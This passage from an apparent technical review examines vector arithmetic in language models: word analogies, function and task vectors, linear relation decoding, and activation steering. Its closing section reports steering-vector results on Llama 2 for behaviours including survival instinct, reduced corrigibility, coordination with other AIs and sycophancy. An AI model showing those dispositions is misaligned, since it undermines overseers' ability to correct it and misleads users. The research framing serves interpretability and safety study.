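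The difference is less impressive than it looks because the sentence questions are easier. Both pairs in a sentence question make the same substitution, doctor to lawyer, whereas man : king and woman : queen have no word in common. If every combination of word and role were assigned a random vector, and each sentence were represented by the sum of its three vectors, all 44,468 parallelograms would be exact, although the vectors would contain no information about doctors or lawyers. The test therefore shows that a sentence's hidden state is close to a sum of separate contributions, but it cannot show that two different word pairs in the same relation share an offset.

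Additivity is still worth establishing, and Zhang and McCoy provide further evidence for it. They refitted the embedding models without any sentence that had one of seven chosen nouns as its subject or one of seven others as its object. On sentences with those held-out noun-role combinations, the formula explained 95.1% of the variance, compared with 97.3% for combinations seen in fitting. What the models learned about a noun in one role therefore carried over to the other.

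They also tested whether the language models use this structure. In a prompt such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", they replaced one hidden state with the corresponding state from the same prompt with "linguist" in place of "actor", and measured how far the answer moved towards "linguist". Substituting states built from the formula had almost the same effect as substituting the real ones, with a correlation above 0.999 across layers and positions in all three models.

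### Predicting the answer's coordinates

Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, looked for vector arithmetic in models completing tasks from examples. They prompted six open models, from GPT-J-6B to Gemma 3 27B, with five example pairs and a final question. The six tasks included capitals, antonyms and English–French translation. They collected the hidden states, rescaled them to length 1, subtracted the average and extracted the 30 directions in which the states varied most.

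Along one such direction, every token has a single coordinate. Lee and Vijayan fitted the equation

answer = α · query + β · separator + γ

to 1,000 example pairs, where the query is a word such as "France" and the separator is the token between the query and its answer. R² measures the fit: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The mean of the three best R² values ranged from 0.65 for English–French in Gemma to 0.99 for several tasks in the older models. With the answers shuffled, the best three averaged 0.02 at most. The control selected its best three directions and layers in the same way, so selection does not explain the gap.

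The equation is much looser than the parallelogram rule, which would require α = 1, β = 0 and the same γ for every pair. Antonyms, for example, reached R² values of 0.86 to 0.97, although no single offset can represent a symmetric relation. A negative α could explain this, since the reflection answer = γ − query takes "up" to "down" and "down" back to "up".

Two other explanations for the high R² do not involve the relation. The separator comes after the query, so its hidden state may already contain the model's prediction of the answer. Tokens from the same example also share their position in the prompt, and shuffling answers across all the examples removes that link as well as the pairing. As a further control, Lee and Vijayan replaced each answer with a neutral token from the same prompt, such as a line break, and R² again stayed below 0.1. A stricter control would swap answers only between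 examples in the same position in different prompts.

They also changed the last separator's hidden state in five middle layers along the three best-fitting directions, and compared this with an equally large change along the three worst-fitting directions. The table shows how often the model's answer changed.

| Model | Best three directions | Worst three directions |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 100% | 10–25% |
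| GPT-NeoX-20B | 96–100% | 8–18% |
| GPT-J-6B | 98–100% | 1–12% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9–72% | 0–6% |

The ranges cover three tasks. Lee and Vijayan write that changes along the worst directions had no effect on the answers, but their figures go up to 25%. A changed answer also doesn't mean that the edit did anything related to the task. Doubling the coordinates along a direction that the model relies on for any purpose could be enough to change the answer.

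### The tests side by side

| Study | Hidden state | Candidates | Question's own items | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahajan and colleagues | LLaMA2, last layer, word alone | About 80,000 words | Excluded | Neighbours of one question word | 14.5% |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-2-7b, chosen layer, word after a phrase | Words in the same task | Allowed | Raw states, all heads, guessing, five-example prompt | 80%, against 47% for raw states |
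| Zhang and McCoy | Small recurrent networks | Sequences in the test | Allowed | Offsets from the fitted formula | 99.2% |
| Zhang and McCoy | Three language models, last layer, full stop | 29,645 sentences | Allowed | Offsets from the fitted formula | Formula as accurate as measured offsets, or more so |
| Lee and Vijayan | Six language models, 30 directions | None | Does not apply | Shuffled answers | R² of 0.65–0.99, against at most 0.02 |

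The first two rows concern the same 7-billion-parameter model. Its raw hidden states scored 14.5% in one study and 47% in the other, even though only the first study made the test easier by excluding the question's words. The studies differ in their questions, layers and prompts, so the gap has no single cause, but the number of candidates alone can make a very large difference. If each wrong word had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being nearer to r than the right word, the right word would be nearest about 94% of the time with 58 wrong candidates and almost never with 80,000. Real candidates are not independent, and most words in a large vocabulary are far from r. Even so, a method that scores 80% with a few dozen candidates could score much lower on the full-vocabulary test used for word vectors.

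The missing experiment would apply the concept lens to hidden states for a full vocabulary, with each word placed after the same introductory phrase, and report accuracy both with the question's own words allowed as answers and with them excluded. An Only-b baseline on the same transformed vectors would show how much of the score with those words excluded comes from the lens drawing related words together, and how much from the offset.

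### Judging the model's answers instead

Another kind of test uses the analogies that language models write instead of their hidden states. Peterson and colleagues had found that similarity to b fitted people's answers better than the parallelogram did. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and Zhu (2026) raised the possibility that the rule was sound and people were not very good at producing analogies. They gave the same problems to language models, and other judges reliably rated the models' answers higher than the human ones. The models' answers also lay closer to the point the parallelogram rule predicts in a space of static word vectors. The higher ratings came from this closer fit and from less reliance on words that come easily to mind, not from sensitivity to local similarity.

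Liu and colleagues then adjusted GloVe vectors to satisfy the parallelogram constraint more closely. The adjusted vectors ranked the answers of both people and models higher and predicted the human ratings better. These results are good evidence that the parallelogram describes good analogies, and they weaken the earlier case against using the rule to judge answers. They don't show how a model arrives at its answers, because a network could give answers that fit a parallelogram in GloVe's space without adding or subtracting any vectors of its own.

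## Adding a relation vector while the model runs

In most of the tests so far, a researcher computed a sum of vectors and searched for the nearest word. In activation arithmetic, the addition happens inside a running model, which can output any token, including the words of the question.

### How Poland becomes Warsaw

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They first looked for such a sum in a model's ordinary processing. Using a technique called the logit lens, they multiplied the hidden state after each layer by the unembedding, as if that layer were the last, and noted the top token. Each prompt contained one worked example, such as the capital of France, followed by the same question about another country.

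GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, has 24 layers, numbered from 0 to 23. When the question was about Poland, the top token was "Poland" after layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. The word that the relation applies to thus surfaces first, and the answer replaces it abruptly. Merullo and colleagues traced the switch to the output of the feed-forward network in layer 19:

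h(after) = h(before) + o

The hidden state decodes to Poland before the addition and to Warsaw after it. The vector o is therefore an offset of the form b* − b between two hidden states at the same position in the same prompt.

The same order of events appeared in three tasks (naming capitals, capitalising a colour word and forming the past tense) and in most of the models tested, from small versions of GPT-2 to BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. It disappeared when the prompt already contained the answer, and "Warsaw" came up at layer 16 without "Poland" before it. Removing 24 feed-forward networks from BLOOM lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model only had to copy colour words, and by 73 points, to 1%, when it had to capitalise them. The feed-forward networks seem to matter mainly when the model has to recall something that is not in the prompt.

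### Moving the update into a nonsense prompt

If o is a general "capital of" vector, it should also work for other countries in prompts that have nothing to do with capitals. To test this, Merullo and colleagues wrote prompts that repeat three random words and a country name, as in "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model naturally continues with "China". They replaced the outputs of the feed-forward networks in the last six layers with the vector o from the question about Poland, and checked whether the model produced "Beijing" instead.

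| Task | Right token on top | Vector had no real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Lowercase to uppercase | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

Adding the vector raised the right answer's rank more often than it made that answer the top prediction. By mean reciprocal rank, the correct capital rose from about 10th to about 3rd, and the correct past tense from about 7th to 3rd. Irregular verbs improved about as much as regular ones. Each vector came from a single prompt, so averaging vectors from several prompts might have helped, as averaging did with static offsets.

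The most common failure was that the vector had little effect, and the country itself usually remained the top prediction. Occasionally the top prediction was the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model only weakly associated some countries with their capitals, for example because those countries appeared rarely in training.

Static word vectors fail in the same way in the unrestricted test, where b usually outranks b*. The nonsense prompt gives b a head start too, since it leads the model to predict "China". If the vector v enters k times and no later layer changes the result, "Beijing" wins only if

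k · v · [ u(Beijing) − u(China) ] > h · [ u(China) − u(Beijing) ]

where h is the hidden state without the vector and u(x) is the unembedding row of token x. Suppose "China" leads by 5 points and each copy of the vector closes the gap by 1. One copy then leaves "China" ahead, while six copies put "Beijing" ahead by 1. The experiments fit this picture. Replacing one layer's output raised the answer but did not bring it to the top, and Merullo and colleagues found that they had to replace several. However, the six replacements also delete whatever those layers would have added, so the procedure is not exactly the same as setting k to 6.

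With the uppercase vector in place of the top third of GPT-2 Medium's feed-forward outputs, accuracy on the task that requires capital letters rose from 4.5% to 29.5%, compared with 41% for the intact model. Subtracting the same vector reduced accuracy to 0%, because it pushed the model towards lowercase. This fits the parallelogram rule, which predicts that subtracting an offset reverses its effect.

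When the question came without a worked example, GPT-2 Medium tended to start a full sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is Warsaw". Inserting the vector raised the share of immediate correct answers from 5.6% to 33.0%. Some of that gain could come from making the model name a city straight away instead of starting a sentence, although it still had to produce the right city.

### Which models and which relations

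On GPT-J, adding the uppercase vector worked very well, but the effect was weaker for the past tense and only slightly positive for capital cities. Merullo and colleagues had to choose the layers by hand for each model, so they could not tell whether GPT-J solves these tasks differently or they had missed the right settings.

The other limit concerns relations that are not one-to-one. Six further tasks on GPT-2 Medium gave the following picture.

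| Task | Type of relation | Accuracy | Did the question's word surface first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to nationality | Many-to-one | 73.2% | No |
| Country to language | Many-to-many | 71.2% | No |
| Animal to kind of animal | Many-to-many | 30.4% | No |
| able to unable | One-to-one | 12.0% | Yes |
| become to becomes | One-to-one | 22.4% | Yes |
| album to albums | One-to-one | 51.6% | Only some of the time |

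This matches the algebra for static vectors, in which no single offset can lead from many inputs to one shared answer. GPT-2 Medium was good at nationalities and languages, so it must have found those answers some other way. The evidence is indirect, though, because the table records whether the question's word appeared in the middle layers, not whether a transplanted vector would have worked. The plurals also fit this explanation badly, since they are one-to-one and among the easiest relations for static vectors.

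### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built relation vectors from attention heads instead of feed-forward networks. They first gave GPT-J prompts with example pairs of opposites and averaged the hidden state at the last token over many prompts. When they added this average at layer 12 to the hidden state for a new word, in a prompt with no examples, GPT-J produced the correct opposite 24.3% of the time.

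To get a stronger vector, they looked for the heads that carry the task:

1. Run the model on correct prompts for a task and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer show a consistent relation.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
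4. Average this rise over many tasks and prompts, and keep the heads with the largest effect.
5. For each task, add up the average outputs of those heads. The sum is the task's function vector.

They kept 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 heads of Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. Most of these heads attend to the answers in the example pairs.

The main test added the function vector to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The prompt contained wrongly paired examples in the shuffled condition and no examples in the other. The figures are averages over six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English–French translation.

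| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These scores cover only questions the model answered correctly given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector restores. Function vectors also did better than the plain average of hidden states, which took GPT-J to 79.5% with shuffled examples and 9.5% without examples.

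The shuffled column corresponds to the tests in which Fournier and colleagues paired countries with the wrong capitals. GPT-J was right 39.1% of the time with wrongly paired examples, evidently because the kind of answer in the prompt already narrows the choice. The rise from there to 90.8% is therefore better evidence that the vector carries the relation than the rise from 5.5% to 57.5%, some of which could come from the vector steering the model toward a type of answer, such as a city. An averaged offset stays the same however one pairs the words, but a function vector can depend on the pairing because the heads process questions and answers together before the averaging. Building a second vector from the same heads on the shuffled prompts would show how much the pairing matters.

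The vectors also worked outside the prompts they came from. In ordinary sentences such as "When I think of x, I usually", the antonym vector made GPT-J produce the correct opposite within five tokens 46% to 68% of the time, compared with under 3% without it. The English–French vector sometimes made the model translate the rest of the sentence too, although it came from examples that contained only single words.

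### What a function vector contains

A function vector could just raise the scores of all the words that fit the task, such as all capital cities, with the model then using its own knowledge of the country to pick the right one. The logit lens partly supports this. The top tokens for the capitals vector were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, and those for the plural vector were plural nouns. But the antonym vector gave words like "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", and the English–French vector gave nonsense.

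Todd and colleagues tested the idea by constructing new vectors that decode to the same tokens. One version had to match only the 100 most likely tokens, and the other had to match the full list of about 50,000. They then inserted these vectors into GPT-J on prompts that contained no examples.

| Task | Function vector | Match on 100 tokens | Match on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
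| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Todd and colleagues concluded that the top tokens are usually not enough, and this holds for four of the tasks. For capitals, a vector that does little more than favour a list of cities recovers over half of the effect, though that figure varied by 18.5 points between runs. This is similar to the result for static vectors, where a* helps by indicating the kind of word to look for even if a is not subtracted.

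Function vectors work when added to early and middle layers, but their effect drops sharply in late ones, which is stronger evidence that they do more than shift the scores of output words. If the addition itself produced the answer, as in a* − a + b, it should work at least as well near the output. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers computation in later layers. This would explain how a single vector can work for antonyms. If the sum had to land on the answer, no single nonzero offset could take both "up" to "down" and "down" to "up", but one vector could trigger a computation that does both.

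### A parallelogram of tasks

Todd and colleagues then applied the parallelogram rule to the tasks themselves. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the task First-Copy returns Italy, First-Capital returns Rome, and Last-Copy returns France. The vector for Last-Capital, which should return Paris, ought to be

Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

They inserted the sum into GPT-J and compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy from the function vector extracted directly from Last-Capital prompts, and with the model's accuracy when given ten examples. These figures cover all questions, including those GPT-J normally gets wrong.

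| Task on the last word of the list | Ten examples | Direct function vector | Sum of three vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Company that makes a product | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |

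The sum beat the direct vector in seven of the eight tasks and beat a prompt with ten examples in three. It failed almost completely on antonyms and translation. Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word from the list and transforming it are separate steps, which separate vectors can trigger. This is a stricter test of vector arithmetic than word analogies, because the sum has to make the model give the right answer, not just be closest to the right vector in a list.

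### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, got a similar result with a different operation. They gave the model example pairs such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by an unrelated dummy word and an arrow, "Plum →". They saved the hidden state at that last arrow from a middle layer and called it the task vector. Then they ran the model on a new prompt containing only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the task vector.

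This procedure adds nothing to the state for "Corn". The later layers have to use attention to retrieve "Corn" from its position in the prompt and combine it with the task vector. The task vector therefore does not need to point from the question to the answer.

Across seven open models and 18 tasks, this preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor a task vector, they reached 10–20%. The figures for LLaMA 13B on some of the tasks follow.

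| Task | No examples | Task vector | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Antonym | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| Person to language | 2% | 76% | 88% |
| Place to continent | 1% | 70% | 80% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Previous letter | 5% | 34% | 50% |

Place to continent and person to language are many-to-one relations, the type for which GPT-2 Medium showed no sign of an additive update. Task vectors preserve these relations almost as well as they preserve antonyms. The algebraic argument against a shared offset still holds, but it does not apply to a vector that later layers use to determine which relation to compute.

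Hendel and colleagues also tested prompts whose examples showed one task while the inserted vector came from another. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector was for the -ing form, the model gave the -ing form 95% of the time. In the other two combinations, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

It is less clear how the model builds such a vector. Hendel and colleagues needed the dummy word because blocking attention to the question worked poorly, and the dummy word may affect the vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the vectors are often weak and mixed with information from the question, and proposes a training method that produces cleaner ones. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, it would resemble the averages of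 example pairs that researchers used with static vectors, except that the model would do the averaging.

### When the format of the question changes

An "opposite of" vector should be the same whether the question is in English or French, open-ended or multiple-choice. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They used three relations (antonym, translation, and category membership, such as table to furniture), each posed as an open question, an open question in another language, and a multiple-choice question.

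Function vectors for the same relation were similar in two languages. In multiple-choice format, however, the antonym and category vectors were similar to each other and unlike the open-format vectors for the same relations. This is partly expected, since the model has to answer with a letter in one format and a word in the other, and the procedure selects heads for their effect on the next token. Selecting the heads on all three formats changed little, as 89 of the top 100 stayed the same.

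Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs depend on the relation and not on the format. For each head, they computed how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, and checked whether the similar pairs shared a relation. They added up the average outputs of the three best heads and called the result a concept vector. Vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions.

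A high similarity is partly guaranteed, because Opiełka and colleagues selected the three heads for this property, out of 1,024 in the smaller model. Inserting the vectors gives better evidence. They gave the models prompts that mixed antonym examples with English–French examples, so that either task was a reasonable continuation, and added an antonym vector. Function vectors pushed the models towards antonyms more strongly than concept vectors did when both came from English antonyms, but less strongly when both came from French antonyms. Neither had much effect when it came from multiple-choice questions.

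Concept vectors needed ten times their natural length to work best, and without any examples in the prompt they did poorly.

| Model | Function vector, no examples | Concept vector, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 50% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 58% | 2% |

A vector for the relation alone seems to leave out details the model needs to answer, such as the form the answer should take. Function vectors contain these details and are therefore less portable. For some questions, the model also produced the right concept vector but a wrong answer, so it can recognise a relation without applying it correctly. The title of *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), a later paper on function and concept vectors, draws the same distinction.

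The relations "previous" and "next" produced no stable vector. Opiełka and colleagues asked for the next item in familiar lists, such as Tuesday after Monday, and for the letter or word that comes after a marker in a made-up sequence. On their scale, no head's outputs matched these two relations across formats better than 0.16, compared with 0.75 for the best match on the verbal relations. The 70B model still got 98% of the familiar lists and 62% of the made-up sequences right. Hendel and colleagues also found that a "next letter" vector worked almost perfectly in several models, so a vector for the next letter of the alphabet exists. There seems to be no single vector that also covers weekdays and made-up sequences.

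The missing vector may limit generalisation. In puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?", the 70B model scored 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% with two letters moved, and 0% with ten or more moved. Opiełka and colleagues link this drop to the lack of a general "next" vector. They only tested linear representations, though, so the models might represent the relation in some other way.

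### Better vectors and harder analogies

Training can improve a function vector. Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted only the vector, so that inserting it made the right answers more likely on a small set of word pairs, sometimes as few as ten. GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks without examples in the prompt rose from 42.3% to 75.2%. The trained vectors also brought GPT-J's internal similarities between relations closer to human judgments. The correlation rose from 0.67 to 0.83 in one experiment, but only from 0.78 to 0.79 in the other.

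A trained vector is weaker evidence about the model than an extracted one, because optimisation may find a vector that works even if the model never produces anything like it. However, training from a random vector tended to give worse results than training from the original function vector, so the function vector must contain something useful.

Kang and colleagues then tackled analogies with unfamiliar relations, such as blindness : sight :: poverty : ?, by mixing the vectors of 118 known relations. Each relation's weight depends on how likely it makes "sight" after "blindness". On 40 analogies between distant subjects, the mixed vector raised the share of cases where GPT-J's top five answers included the right word from 49% to 61%. The paper calls this a 19% increase, but the difference is 12 points, or about 24% in relative terms. On SAT questions, the gain was 18.6 points for GPT-J and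 4.4 to 12.9 points for three other models. Results improved little on close analogies such as blindness : sight :: deafness : ?. Kang and colleagues explain that associations between words, which the Only-b baseline measures, are enough to solve these.

For the same reason, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, removed every analogy that a model could answer without the first pair, such as when it completed "1984 is to" with George Orwell. They also removed questions where the model didn't know the facts when asked directly. This makes their test much cleaner than reporting a score alongside a baseline.

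Lee and colleagues then studied the remaining analogies, which the models had got wrong. Replacing the first pair with one from a question the model had answered correctly fixed 32% to 38% of the errors in three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For the errors that remained, they copied the hidden state of the second term, such as "Jane Austen" in "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", into the position of the word "as". This fixed another 26% to 38%, which is an upper limit because they report the combination of layers with the highest gain. They conclude that models often encode the relation but fail to apply it to the new word.

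Blocking attention to "Jane Austen" (a* in the word-vector test) or "1984" (b) made a difference, but blocking attention to the first word, "Persuasion" (a), made little. The model may still use a, because the hidden state for "Jane Austen" comes later in the sentence and can already include information about "Persuasion".

### Addition in a one-layer model

A tiny model makes it easier to study whether a transformer would learn by itself to add a relation vector. In the proof by Bu and colleagues, the artificial data already contained the same offset for every pair. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used arbitrary symbols instead, so the model had to arrange the vectors itself. Two groups of ten symbols had the same internal relations, and a special token f stood for the step from a symbol in one group to its counterpart in the other.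 A one-layer transformer saw most of these steps in training and had to infer the rest.

The model memorised the training facts first, then learned to chain two relations, and only later managed the analogies. By then, the token f attended to the source symbol, and the difference between the target's unembedding row and the source's vector pointed increasingly in the direction of f. The model was approximately computing

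target ≈ source + f

The default settings held out only one of the ten steps, which is a very small test. The ability also depended on the training settings. It did not appear with too few relations or too many missing steps, and in some runs it appeared and then vanished.

Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models by defining two small groups of tokens in the prompt. As the probability of the right answer rose in the later layers, the Dirichlet energy, which is the sum of squared distances between the vectors of matching items, fell. This energy measures how close the items are, not whether their offsets are parallel. Five parallel offsets of length 3 have an energy of 45, while five offsets of length 1 in unrelated directions have an energy of 5. The Gemma result therefore has the same weakness as the original analogy test, in which closeness between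 b and b* can be mistaken for a shared offset. Minegishi and colleagues say that much of their evidence about mechanisms is correlational.

### A matrix in place of the offset

An offset moves every word by the same amount. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), by Evan Hernandez and colleagues, replaced it with a matrix W and a bias b, which is a fixed vector. The pair takes the subject's hidden state s, for example at the last token of "Miles Davis", to an estimate of the model's final hidden state, from which the unembedding should produce "trumpet":

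answer state ≈ W s + b

An offset is the special case in which W is the identity matrix, so Ws = s. A general W can also drop information. If blood is (1, 3) and cherry is (1, −2), and only the first coordinate represents colour, a matrix that keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero maps both words to (1, 0). An offset can't do this because adding the same vector to both words leaves them 5 units apart.

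The matrix comes from the model itself and requires no training. Let F be the computation that the model performs from s to the final state in a prompt that asks for the relation. The Jacobian J of F is a table that records how much each number in the output changes when one number in the input changes slightly. Near a known subject s₀, F is roughly a straight-line function:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J (s − s₀) = J s + [ F(s₀) − J s₀ ]

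The matrix is J and the bias is the term in brackets, averaged over several example subjects. The main measure is faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the estimate and the model's own computation give the same top token.

Hernandez and colleagues compared this map with simpler ones, which correspond closely to rules from the word-vector debate.

| Map | Formula | Counterpart for word vectors | Result |
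|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | s | b alone, with no offset | Low faithfulness |
| Translation | s + b | Averaged offset | Low faithfulness |
| Matrix and bias | W s + b | None | High for some relations, poor for others |

They concluded that both the matrix and the bias are necessary. Faithfulness was also low when a matrix and bias were applied to the subject's static token vector, before any layer had processed it, so the earlier layers must contribute something beyond the identity of the word. For some relations, even the matrix and bias together failed. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no method matched its answers more than 6% of the time, so the model must reach those answers through a more complicated computation.

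The plain offset may have done poorly because relations need a matrix. It may also have done poorly because s comes from a middle layer and the answer state from the last, and models may represent the same information differently in the two layers. W can also convert from one layer's representation to the other's, while an offset can only be added to s. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an offset would fail between two states from the same layer. Feucht and colleagues got the arithmetic to work for capitals within a single layer, after filtering the states through attention heads.

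*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) dropped the bias from the formula and found that the matrix alone did nearly as well on grammatical relations in GPT-J and Llama 7B. If the model added a fixed vector d to the subject, F(s) would be s + d, its Jacobian would be the identity matrix, and dropping the bias would lose d. The result is therefore evidence against a plain offset in these models for grammatical relations, which work best with static vectors. The study did not test whether editing hidden states with these matrices changes the model's output. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the matrix and the bias but fits them with a parameterised function instead of taking the Jacobian.

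The most serious challenge is that these maps may not capture the relation itself. Merullo, Smith and colleagues found in 2025 that such maps work best when subjects and answers often occur together in the training text. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) estimated a Jacobian from subjects in a neutral prompt that specifies no relation. This general map ranked the model's answer highly for exactly those relations where the maps of Hernandez and colleagues were faithful. The paper favours the explanation that some answers are salient, meaning that the subject's hidden state promotes them whatever the question.

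The Only-b critique also applies here. A neutral map applied to France contains no information about whether the question concerns the capital or the language, yet it may rank both "Paris" and "French" highly. A map for "capital of" then only has to select among a few words that already rank highly. To measure what the relation adds, one could apply the maps for "capital of" and "language of" to the same countries and count how often the answer changes from the capital to the language, such as from "Paris" to "French".

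## Contrast vectors for behaviours under the same checks

A relation vector moves a model from one item to another, such as from a country to its capital, while a contrast vector changes a behaviour, such as flattery or refusal, in whatever the model writes next. Researchers also compute contrast vectors by subtraction, taking the average difference in hidden states between prompts that show the behaviour and matched prompts that do not. A behaviour usually has no single right answer, so each check from the word-vector debate needs some adapting.

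### One pair of prompts or hundreds

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced activation addition, which needs only two prompts. To make a model's text more affectionate, they used "Love" and "Hate":

1. Run the model on each prompt and save the hidden states just before a chosen layer.
2. Subtract the "Hate" states from the "Love" states, position by position.
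3. Multiply the difference by a coefficient c.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the result to the hidden states at its first positions, and let the model continue.

At those positions the new state is

h′ = h + c · [ h(Love) − h(Hate) ]

The experiments mainly used GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. A vector made from "weddings" and a blank prompt worked best at layer 6, where over 90% of continuations contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without the vector.

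Contrastive activation addition replaces the single pair with an average. Its source is Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which many later papers cite under the name Rimsky. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. One letter belongs to the answer that shows the behaviour and the other to its opposite. With N questions (290 to 1,000 per behaviour), the vector is

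v = (1/N) Σ_i [ h(question i, matching letter) − h(question i, other letter) ]

The program then adds λv to the hidden state at every position after the user's prompt, where λ is the multiplier.

| | Word analogy | Activation addition | Contrastive activation addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | king − man | One pair of prompts | Average of hundreds of pairs |
| Added to | woman | First positions of the prompt | Every position after the prompt |
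| Multiplier | 1 | Tuned, usually 3 to 20 | Mostly −2 to 2 |
| What follows | Search for the nearest word | The remaining layers | The remaining layers |

Turner and colleagues mention word vectors in one sentence, writing that "arithmetic on word vectors can capture some parts of semantic reasoning" and giving analogies as an example. They cite Mikolov's papers but none of the critiques. Panickssery and colleagues do not mention word vectors. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), makes the link most explicitly, tracing steering back to king − man + woman. It also uses "programmer − man + woman ≈ homemaker" to illustrate how gender and profession can share a direction. Nissim and colleagues had found years earlier that "homemaker" appears only when the search excludes the analogy's input words.

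Mikolov and colleagues had already gained accuracy by averaging ten offsets. To see the effect of averaging, suppose all pair differences have the same length and any two have a cosine of 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees. A single difference then has a cosine of about 0.32 with the direction they share, an average of ten about 0.73, and an average of 150 about 0.97. In real data, Braun found that for most of 36 behaviours the average of 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the average of 500, although the 150 came from the same 500, which raises the figure somewhat. A stable average therefore does not prove that the pairs agree.

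Because the multiplier can be chosen freely, the test is even easier to pass. For two offsets of equal length, b* outranks b when the angle between them is less than 60 degrees, but a multiplier of 10 raises that limit to 87 degrees. Turner and colleagues used a multiplier of 10 for their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, which made the addition nearly ten times as long as the hidden state it modified. They estimate that the vector then makes up about 90% of the state at the positions where it is added. Panickssery and colleagues kept their multipliers small because larger ones made the text worse.

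### Two answers or free text

A word-vector test picks its answer from a whole vocabulary, whereas the usual test of a contrast vector compares only two answers to a multiple-choice question. The score can also improve without changing the model's choice. For example, if the answer that matches the behaviour trails by 3 points before steering and by 1 point after, the score improves but the model still gives the other answer.

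Panickssery and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate free-text answers from 0 to 10 for how much of the behaviour they showed. The table combines their results for Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13, with 50 test questions per behaviour. The columns give the multiplier.

| Behaviour | Choice, −1 | Choice, 0 | Choice, +1 | Text, −1 | Text, 0 | Text, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
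| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Myopic reward (preferring rewards now) | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

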